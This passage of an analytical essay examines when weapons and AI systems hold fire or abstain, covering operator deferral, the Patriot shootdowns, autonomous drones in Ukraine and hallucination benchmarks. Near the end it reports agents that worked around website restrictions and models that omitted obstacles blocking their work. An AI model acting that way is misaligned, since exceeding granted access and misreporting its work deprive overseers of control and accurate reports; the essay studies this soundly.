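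These reasons are plausible, but military training could also help, since it can include practice with the particular machine and its failures. Training does not always prevent mistakes, however. In 2003, crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified. Until there is more evidence on trained operators, the clinicians are probably a better guide than people recruited online, because the clinicians, like military operators, were professionals doing a familiar job.

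Even an unbiased operator can have little influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to measure how much a person contributes to a system's outcomes, with autonomous weapons as their main example. They find that the contribution is often small even when the person has important functions. An operator who gets all information about a target from the machine and cannot check it independently can do little except agree. The model assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of how both the person and the machine perform, so any exact figure for a real weapon would be doubtful. Even without an exact figure, the operator needs some information that the recognizer did not supply, such as a second camera view or a report from troops nearby.

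### An army proposal for adjustable oversight

The military design closest to learning to defer comes from the US Army War College. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff (2022), in *Expediting the targeting process responsibly using artificial intelligence*, expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day. If analysts had to check everything the AI detected, some targets would move or open fire while waiting in the queue. The proposed controller sets how many steps a person must verify for each target. A human officer always makes the final decision to fire, so the weapon would not be autonomous.

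The controller has two inputs, the recognizer's confidence and the tolerance for risk that the commander sets with a dial. Each can be low, moderate or high, and nine rules set the level of human oversight for the combinations. Low confidence with low tolerance requires maximum oversight, in which people verify every step. High confidence with high tolerance requires minimum oversight, in which AI carries out every step before the final authorization. Under moderate oversight, a person checks the target's identity or the risk of unintended harm only if the AI's assessment does not meet a strict threshold.

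Fuzzy logic smooths the boundaries between these categories. In Lowrance and colleagues' example, a confidence of 66 out of 100 counts as half moderate and half high, and a tolerance of 33 as half low and half moderate. Four rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Minimum oversight scores 0, moderate 0.5 and maximum 1. If two rules assign moderate oversight, one minimum and one maximum, the weighted average is 0.5. The controller imposes minimum oversight below 0.25 and maximum above 0.75, so this target gets moderate oversight.

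The dial is easier for a commander to use than a softmax threshold, and it makes sense to require more checks in a city than in open country. But a tolerance of 33 does not correspond to any number of false engagements, so the commander cannot tell how much risk the setting accepts. The controller applies a threshold that moves with the dial rather than learning when to defer, and it does not take into account how well the analysts would do or how many cases they already have.

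The controller also relies on the recognizer's own confidence, so the Air Force system that reported 90% confidence at about 25% accuracy would have led it to make fewer checks. Lowrance and colleagues argue that a commander can accept this risk more easily because an officer still makes the final decision. But if the AI has done all the earlier steps, that officer depends on its output and is in the position Douer and Meyer describe. At two minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take one officer more than 33 hours. The paper suggests giving several officers the authority to decide and sending targets to less busy units, and leaves experiments to future work.

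### One operator, sixty questions

An operator can quickly become the bottleneck. Suppose a group of drones detects 600 objects an hour and defers on 10% of them, sending one operator 60 questions an hour. If each question takes two minutes, the operator can answer only 30, and the system applies its default to the other 30. A commander could truthfully report that the system refers every doubtful case to a human, although a human decides only half of them.

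If the default is to hold fire, the drones leave 30 objects alone, some of which will be real targets. If the default is to act on the machine's label, and the machine is wrong in 10% of these cases, about three of the 30 decisions will be wrong. The default therefore matters as much as the rule for deferring, even for a weapon that requests more operator input, as the Pentagon's directive allows.

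The operator could work faster. Suppose that the operator errs on 5% of cases when given a minute for each, but on 20% when given five seconds. At a minute each, all 60 questions fit into the hour and the operator gets about three wrong, compared with six for the machine. But the questions will not arrive at even intervals. If a column of twelve vehicles appears and the drones need answers within a minute, the operator has five seconds for each. At that speed, the operator would get about twelve of 60 questions wrong, so deferring would double the machine's error rate.

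This comparison depends on the machine's error rate among the deferred cases, which is usually higher than its average. The recognizer in the earlier hypothetical example was wrong on 8% of all vehicles but on 22% of those whose labels it withheld. A hurried operator who errs on 20% of the withheld cases is slightly better. Neither error rate is low enough for a strike if a false engagement is 100 times as bad as a missed target, so the drones should hold fire whenever the operator has no time to consider the question properly.

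The system should therefore limit how many questions it sends to an operator. It could send only as many as the operator has time to answer well, starting with those whose answers would reduce the expected loss most, and hold fire in the remaining cases. A second operator would provide just enough time for 60 two-minute questions, but some would still wait whenever several came at once.

### When the link fails

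The operator may also be out of reach. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists limited bandwidth, delay and intermittent signals among the difficulties that military robots face. Even when the link works, it can be so slow that the operator must either answer late or judge from a poorer image. At 50 kilobits a second, a 500-kilobyte image takes 80 seconds to send. Compressing it to a tenth of the size reduces that to eight seconds, but may remove the detail that distinguishes a tank from a truck. Learning to defer often assumes that the person knows something the model does not, but an operator on a weak link may see less than the recognizer did. Engineers should therefore measure operators' accuracy on the compressed images.

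Losing the link to the operator does not make the label any more certain, so it should not lower the cut-off for engaging. In the example with p at 0.9, engaging then has an expected loss of 10 and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.9, so the weapon should hold fire. An enemy can exploit this rule by jamming the link. Jamming is likely to be heaviest near valuable targets, so a weapon that holds fire whenever it cannot reach the operator will miss more real targets than it would if the link failed at random. Commanders will be tempted to let the weapon act on its own label instead, but then enemy jamming would remove the human from the decision.

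Joint training can make such a failure worse. A recognizer trained to defer some kinds of case to the operator may be poor at those cases, and without a link it cannot defer them. Engineers should therefore test the recognizer both alone and with an operator. They should also either set a stricter cut-off for flight without a link or add a second recognizer trained to work alone.

Hepworth and colleagues approach distance differently, arguing that "meaningful human control", a common phrase in the debate over autonomous weapons, assumes close supervision of machines with little autonomy. They prefer "meaningful human command", modelled on the way officers give subordinates a goal, limits and an acceptable level of risk and then let them act. Commanders would then settle more of the rules before the link fails. However, advance orders cannot help a drone identify an unexpected object, such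 as a combine harvester. A human subordinate could work out what the commander would have wanted, but the drone has only its labels and its cut-off to go on.

### The missing data on operators

To learn when to defer, a system needs cases that include the image, the true label and the operator's answer. Such records are hard to obtain even in civilian research. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data for that reason. Verma and Nalisnick's test and Zhang and colleagues' study used simulated experts. Mou and colleagues replayed some real answers, but only about everyday photographs, and say their method needs testing with real professionals before any high-stakes use.

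In war, the system may never receive the true label, especially if the operator refuses a strike and the vehicle drives away. Records from real engagements would therefore contain more evidence about wrong approvals than about wrong refusals, and a system trained on them could misestimate how cautious its operators are.

Exercises could supply the labels, since the organizers know what every vehicle is. But estimating a 5% error rate to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 answers. At two minutes each, that is about 60 hours for one operator in one set of conditions. Night images, poor links and the end of a long shift would each need separate trials. Pooling many operators would reduce the burden, and Madras and colleagues suggest that a model trained on some decision-makers could work with others. Even so, operators in an exercise know that no one will die,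 so their error rates may differ from those in combat.

A military without such data could start with a plain threshold and strict limits on the number of questions sent to operators. It could also mix test images in with the real ones and record how operators answer them. Unlike an average score from training, those records would show whether operators were still getting the doubtful cases right near the end of a shift.

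## Weapons already designed to hold fire

Weapons that stop themselves are much older than target recognizers. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines banned torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their mark and drifting mines that stay dangerous for more than an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Most weapons that hold fire today are similar in that a clock, a boundary or a person stops them, and uncertainty about a target's label has little effect on whether they fire.

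### Clocks, boundaries and wave-offs

The CBU-105, an American bomb made by Textron, scatters 40 small warheads that scan the ground for vehicles with infrared and laser sensors. Textron says that a warhead that finds no target destroys itself within seconds, and that a timer disables any that land intact. The sensors have to compare what they detect with a stored target profile, so there must be a threshold for what counts as a match. Engineers set that threshold in advance, and the warhead attacks any vehicle that fits the profile, even if it is a bus, without estimating whether the threshold suits the terrain below.

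The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions made such features a legal requirement for the states that joined it. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and attack a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it, for instance when its battery runs out. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which carries two submunitions, qualifies for the exemption, but the CBU-105 does not.

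The convention requires two mechanisms because the first can fail. After air strikes by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch found CBU-105 warheads that had neither hit a target nor destroyed themselves. Under a 1996 protocol on landmines, no more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. So if 1,000 of 10,000 mines fail to self-destruct in time, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them. No treaty sets a comparable figure for how reliably a weapon with a target recognizer must hold fire.

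The original version of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile made by MBDA, uses radar to search for armoured vehicles and needs no guidance after launch. The aircrew can program it to start searching only beyond a chosen point, so that it passes over friendly troops. If it finds no target in the search area, it destroys itself. MBDA added laser guidance for use in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to pick each target.

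Limiting a weapon's area and time of operation reduces the number of objects it meets but not its chance of error on each one. For the drone with a 39% chance of striking a non-target during a mission, halving the search area lowers that chance to 22% if it also halves the number of non-targets. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system can do before anyone can correct it. An autonomous weapon with many rounds could keep attacking the wrong things until it ran out, and others of the same type could fail in the same way at the same time. Limits on area and time reduce that harm even when nobody knows what the failure will be.

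Many loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they attack, leave the decision to strike to an operator. AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" feature for its Switchblade that lets an operator watching the video break off an attack and choose another target. Israel Aerospace Industries describes a similar abort for the Harop, which then returns to circling. Because the doubt that stops these weapons is the operator's, the safeguard depends on a working link and enough time to use it.

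Israel's Iron Dome system calculates where an incoming rocket will land and holds fire if the rocket is heading for open ground.

| Weapon | What stops it | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| CBU-105, SMArt 155 | No match before a set time or height | Destroys itself |
| Brimstone, radar mode | No match inside the search area | Destroys itself |
| Switchblade, Harop | The operator calls off the attack | Flies on and waits |
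| Iron Dome | A predicted impact on open ground | Launches nothing |

There appears to be no public documentation of a fielded weapon that holds fire because a learned measure of uncertainty is too high. Such weapons may exist, since makers rarely publish a seeker's decision rules. Any drone that finds objects with a neural network probably discards detections below some score, as such software normally does. This is the crudest form of selective prediction, and a cut-off chosen to keep false detections off a screen does not reflect the harm of a false engagement.

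### The ethical governor

The best-known proposal for making a robot refuse comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin set out the design in *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007) and, with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, built a prototype described in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and runs through a series of checks:

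1. Has someone authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and is there a military need?
2. Has the system identified the target well enough?
3. Does the attack violate any prohibition drawn from the laws of war?
4. Do the rules of engagement or the mission orders require this attack?
5. Is there a combination of weapon, aim point and release position that keeps the expected civilian harm within what the military need justifies?

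If any check fails, the robot does not fire. It reports and carries on with its mission. If the target has surrendered, it instead signals friendly forces to take the prisoner. In one simulation, based on an event in Afghanistan in 2006, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. They are lawful targets by type, but the governor blocks the attack because of where they are.

The fourth check matters most for abstention. Even when no prohibition applies, the robot must have a positive instruction to attack that kind of target. There is no such instruction for an object nobody thought of, such as the combine harvester, so the robot holds fire by default.

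That default works only if the recognizer does not mistake the harvester for a tank. The second check is the natural place to use a measure of doubt, but the governor gets that measure from elsewhere, and Arkin's team acknowledges assuming that the robot can tell targets apart and accurately estimate its own certainty. An overconfident recognizer, like the one in the Air Force's missile test, could therefore get a wrong target past the second check. The governor is more reliable when its facts do not come from the recognizer, as when a cemetery is mapped before launch, but a child in the back of a truck cannot be mapped in advance.

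Arkin and Ulam also proposed an "ethical adaptor" that raises a variable they call guilt when a strike does more civilian harm than the system predicted. When guilt passes set levels, the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons for the rest of the mission. Of the designs here, this comes closest to detecting that conditions have changed. Like adaptive conformal inference, though, it reacts only after the harm, and it needs a person or a system to count the casualties.

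### Minimally-just AI

*AI in Weapons: The Moral Imperative for Minimally-Just Autonomy* (2018), by the Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, proposes weapons that make only part of the moral decision about an attack. A "maximally-just" machine would make the whole decision, which Scholz and Galliott regard as a distant prospect. A "minimally-just" one would only recognize what must not be attacked, such as a person surrendering or a vehicle or building marked with a red cross, and hold fire. Someone else would still pick the target. For example, a guided bomb heading for coordinates that an officer approved an hour ago could turn away from an ambulance that has since arrived.

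A system that can only cancel a strike is far easier to justify than an autonomous weapon because it doesn't have to be accurate enough to choose targets. Without the system, the same bomb would hit the ambulance every time. If the system recognizes nine in ten marked ambulances, it prevents nine in ten of those strikes and adds none.

Opponents can imitate protected status, however. If a painted cross turns a missile away, an army can paint crosses on its tanks. Scholz and Galliott reply that the law already forbids misuse of the emblem, so an enemy who did this would commit a further violation. The reply is partly fair, since human pilots face the same trick. But a pilot may see that a tank with a cross on it is still a tank, whereas a trick that works on one copy of a recognizer works on every copy. Letting a commander switch the refusal off would limit the damage, but it would also remove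 the protection from real ambulances nearby.

A deeper objection is that a minimally-just weapon holds fire only when it detects something protected, so anything that hides the protective mark makes it more likely to strike. In fog, a system that abstains when unsure should hold fire more often, while a minimally-just one will miss more red crosses and hold fire less often. It also doesn't protect the many civilians who carry no emblem, such as the children on a school bus. Its supporters can answer that a partial safeguard is better than none. That is right for a weapon that would otherwise strike regardless, but it is a bad argument for letting a weapon choose its own targets. The governor's default is safer for that purpose because it withholds fire unless there is a reason to shoot.

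### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft within two weeks. Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the launch, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Patriot classified objects by their flight profile and by whether they answered a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF). The profile for anti-radiation missiles was very broad because it covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado fit it when the aircraft began to descend.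 The Tornado did not answer the query, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not use a second, unencrypted type of query because it had not loaded the codes.

The system thus treated silence as evidence of an enemy. The strength of that evidence depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to answer. If one in twenty fails to answer, silence multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by at most 20. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The board also counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 allied sorties, or about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the odds that an object is hostile start at 1 to 4,000, a twentyfold increase would bring them only to 1 to 200.

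A human decided to fire. According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and the operator accepted the machine's label. The control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, as MIT Technology Review describes, so the crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to act. The Ministry of Defence found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

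The battery also had little outside information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing criticized the training because officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

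The Army's first remedy was a hold-fire rule, and it led directly to the second shootdown. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, recounts this in *Patriot Wars*. Commanders had units put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, apparently found a US Navy F-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

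The standby rule kept the launcher from firing but did not change how the system classified a track. Once someone lifted the rule, the system acted on a false track as it would have without the rule. Patriot could also abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not done so. Hawley regards the recommendation as hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do.

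Patriot's error rate is far higher per engagement than per sortie. Two of its 11 engagements hit allied aircraft, a rate of 18%, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Two errors in 41,000 sorties is a rate of 0.005%.

Distribution shift also affects rules written by hand, such as Patriot's classification rules. An engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few friendly aircraft to hit. The Defense Science Board likewise judged that the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the airspace over Iraq.

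After a Patriot unit shot down the F-18, the Air Force took away the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for each launch. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be given, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. He calls it lucky that no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army also added oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's labels. But it did not lengthen training much, and Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests when events did not follow the planned scenario.

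He concludes that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system". People with good information can do better. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because, as Scharre recounts, a first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him. Petrov used knowledge that the sensors did not supply, and agreement among inputs is no substitute for such knowledge. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes an incident in Afghanistan in 2009 in which he authorized fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion, and two of his own Rangers were wounded.

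### Drones near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia

The two most discussed cases of 2026 involve drones with far fewer restraints. In June, *New Scientist* reported a Ukrainian test from about mid-2024. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and two Russian soldiers died. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company made the drones. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He added that the drones had no connection and sent no video. His company has not repeated the test.

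Kyiv has not confirmed the reported attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and notes that Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and engage targets without a human. The drones sent back no data, so the number of deaths must come from another source, and nobody can check the recognizer's input.

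If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the only restraint was the choice of area. This assumes that everyone in the area was a lawful target, which makes doubt about how to label a person irrelevant. The assumption may have been nearly true on that stretch of front, but it would be false for a wounded soldier, a soldier trying to surrender, or a resident who had stayed behind. No published account describes a rule that would have spared them.

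The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better because investigators have wreckage. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. *The New York Times* reported in August that the drone responsible had chosen its final target itself. According to Meduza's (2026) summary, the investigation concluded this because the drones had cameras but no antennas, none of the group of about six was transmitting, and they carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. One computer was also unencrypted, and on it Ukrainian experts found terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. These findings come from one side in the war, although The Insider reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the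 modules were its own.

An operator apparently sent the drone to the petrol station, where it was to pick out propane tanks, but The Insider reports that it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. So a wrong label does not seem to have caused the deaths. A cut-off on the recognizer's score would probably not have prevented them, though a fuze that made the warhead safe when the approach failed might have. Some of the other drones landed without exploding, but nobody has reported whether a safeguard or a fault was the cause.

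Even a perfect recognizer would not have made the attack safe, because propane tanks at a city petrol station are next to people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) notes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators chose a target category, not a victim. None of the published accounts mentions an abstention rule in the code.

More such cases are likely. Meduza reports that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. It also reports that, according to former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea.

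### When holding fire costs lives

The fallback action can also cause harm. A warhead that destroys itself in mid-air scatters fragments, and one that fails to self-destruct can lie unexploded and go off later, as a landmine does. An operator who calls off a munition in flight needs somewhere safe to send it. A defensive weapon that holds fire may let an attack through, which can be the worst outcome.

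On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. A 1992 report by Congress's auditors, quoted in The Register (2004), traced the failure to a small software rounding error that accumulated in the system's clock. After about 100 hours of continuous running, the clock was a third of a second out, so Patriot searched for the Scud more than 600 metres from its actual position and found nothing. The battery was not following a rule to hold fire, but the result was the same. In 2003 Patriot also did not engage several Iraqi missiles, and the Army's account does not fully explain why, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

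Under Chow's rule, this can move the cut-off a long way. Suppose, crudely, that a missed missile kills 28 people, as at Dhahran, and shooting down an aircraft by mistake kills two, as with the Tornado. Firing then has the lower expected loss of life whenever the chance that the target is a missile is above one in 15, or about 7%. A weapon that required 99% certainty would let through missiles it should have shot at.

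Even so, a cut-off of 7% would not have justified firing at everything that looked suspicious in 2003. If the starting odds are one missile for every 4,000 friendly flights, the evidence must favour a missile by about 286 to 1 to reach that cut-off, compared with 396,000 to 1 for a cut-off of 99%. A broad flight profile and an unanswered radio query might well fall short of 286 to 1. The crew could have strengthened the evidence by waiting, and commanders could have changed the starting odds by reserving corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board recommended. Either would have helped to distinguish Tornados from missiles. Taking away the authority to fire protected the aircraft but left people under the missiles' path exposed to any further missiles.

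## What this shows about AI systems that know when not to act

A drone may leave a vehicle alone because its recognizer has low confidence that the vehicle is a tank. The recognizer may instead have high confidence that the vehicle is an ambulance, which the drone's rules forbid it to attack, or the vehicle may be just outside the area the operator marked on the map. General AI systems decline to act for similar reasons. A chatbot may decline to give the date of a battle because it can't answer reliably, or refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent even though it could. An AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as running programs or filling in web forms, may stop because nobody authorized it to use a site.

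These cases differ in what would make the system act. A system that abstains because it is uncertain may act once it has more evidence, but more evidence does not lift a refusal on principle. A clearer image of the ambulance only confirms that the drone must not attack. A limit set by others applies until someone with authority changes it, regardless of what information the system has. A chatbot that refuses every request for a nerve agent may still make up a stranger's birthday, so success at one kind of restraint is weak evidence of success at the others.

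### A rule added to the model or learned by it

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) compares abstaining because of doubt with what philosophers call suspension of judgment, the neutral position between belief and disbelief. In an attached system, a separate component decides whether to use the classifier's answer. It can run before the classifier and reject unusual inputs, or afterwards and reject answers whose certainty is below a threshold. In a merged system, "abstain" is one of the classifier's own outputs, and the classifier learns during training when to use it.

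Engineers can teach a merged system to abstain by labelling some training examples "abstain", but people often cannot tell which cases will be hard for the machine. Engineers can instead change the penalties, for example to 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one and 0.2 for an abstention. The classifier then learns to abstain whenever its best label has less than an 80% chance of being right, as Chow's rule requires.

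Schuster prefers merged systems because they come closer to suspending judgment. In an attached system with a threshold, the classifier has already labelled the dog a husky, and the threshold only determines whether that label is certain enough. A person who suspends judgment responds to the original question about the dog.

The distinction is sound but a poor guide to designing a weapon. A commander can raise an attached cut-off for use in a city without retraining the recognizer, and testers can examine the cut-off separately. A check that runs before the recognizer can also use other readings, such as altitude. A merged system can learn more complicated patterns, such as which cases an operator handles well, but changing its penalties usually means retraining and retesting it. A weapon could have both, with the attached check able to overrule the recognizer.

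### How often current models guess

When a chatbot writes "I don't know", it is usually abstaining in the merged way, because it learned to write that phrase as it learned to write its other responses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses factual questions to measure how often models abstain when they should. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 59% means that, of every 100 questions a model failed to answer correctly, it answered 59 wrongly.

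Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11%, and its Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model tested.

This rate is not the selective risk, but the test's net score makes it possible to estimate that too. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and it is 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5. Combining these scores with the rates gives the following approximate results per 100 questions, with partial answers counted as abstentions:

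| | Right | Wrong | Acceptance rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 83% | 21% |

Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers than Carbon and 13 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer were 100 times as bad as a right one is good, both models would do worse than a system that never answered, unless they became much more selective.

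Knowing more does not prevent a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses even though only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers a larger share of questions correctly. The guessing rate also partly reflects which questions a model fails to answer correctly, since a well-informed model fails mostly on the harder ones. But developers can apparently change the rate a great deal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the first version of the test, and Argon had a rate of 4% about a year later, although the questions changed in between.

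### Why a test can teach guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to produce text like its training data. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out a birthday it has not learned. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

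Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

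p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 75% carries a penalty of 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2), and one of 90% carries a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 9, Carbon's answers in the table would earn roughly 18 points per 100 questions, while Opus 5.5 would lose about 90. Both might do better if the instructions told them the penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want it stated. Testers could then raise t and check whether the model answers fewer questions and gets fewer of them wrong.

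Weapon trials can create the same incentive. If testers count the targets hit but not the vehicles correctly spared when the recognizer was unsure, a designer can get a better score by setting a low cut-off. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base the penalty on real harm, because the harm depends on the application and the user. A weapon has a much narrower purpose, so its testers could try, though they would still have to agree on how bad a false engagement is.

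### Questions with no right answer

Some questions have no answer, such as one about the second wife of a man who married once. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises, missing details, unknown answers or outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which reasoning models are explicitly trained on.

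One possible reason is that training for reasoning usually rewards a final answer that software can check, so a model gets little practice at concluding that a problem has no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but often answer unsolvable ones anyway. The paper also proposes a way to make them abstain more often.

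These results are more than a year old, and newer models may do better. The recent guessing rates do not show whether they do, because they come from a test of factual recall. Argon's 4% rate means that it rarely makes up a fact it cannot recall, which is a different skill from noticing a false premise. Target recognition has a similar division between ambiguous images and objects that are not in the system's library.

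### Giving up partway

A reasoning model can also stop partway through a problem that it is unlikely to solve. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for stopping before the model has written out a wrong answer in full. At each token, which is a word or part of one, the system estimates V, the chance that the final answer will be right given the text so far. It stops if V falls below r, the value of a fallback such as passing the problem to a person or a stronger model, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. With r at 0.3, the model would continue while V was 0.6 and stop if an algebra mistake lowered V to 0.25.

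The researchers estimated V with a probe, a small network trained on the model's internal activity during past attempts, each labelled by whether its final answer was right. They prove that if V were known exactly, stopping by this rule would never have a lower expected reward than always finishing. The rule can still do worse than one that checks only at a fixed later point, because a line of reasoning that looks hopeless sometimes reaches the right answer.

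On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, a small model called Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When the system stopped it on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the earlier methods. On 1,000 problems, that means 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones instead of 160 right and 840 wrong. The average payoff is

abstention rate × r + (1 − abstention rate) × accuracy on the rest,

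so stopping this often beats answering everything if r is above about 0.11.

A drone could not use the rule unchanged. Abandoning a calculation has no effect on the outside world, and r stays the same throughout. During a dive, the value of pulling away falls as the drone nears the ground, and it may reach zero. The drone would then continue under the rule even if V were 0.01, because the rule treats a wrong answer as worth 0. A rule for weapons would have to give a wrong strike a large negative value.

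### Agents that work around a restriction

Ensuring that a model stops is harder when it can take actions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reports that the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

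A better measure of doubt might not have prevented this. An agent can be right about how a website works and that its workaround will succeed, yet still lack permission to use it. Anthropic removed the access, a remedy that does not depend on the model's judgment. Older munitions that hold fire use the same principle, since the recognizer cannot extend the timer. A software agent may be able to change or bypass its own limits, so engineers need to enforce them somewhere it cannot reach.

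An agent that stops should also report that it stopped. Otherwise, the user may think the work is finished. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes two tests in which the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool made such omissions much less common. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is designed to avoid this problem, because a robot that blocks its own attack has to report that it did so.

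### What militaries want from language models

There is little public evidence about what militaries want, but the American examples suggest that they want systems to refuse less often on principle and abstain more often when uncertain. The Pentagon's demand that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, and its dispute with Anthropic, concerned limits that a company wanted to keep, not whether a model should report its uncertainty.

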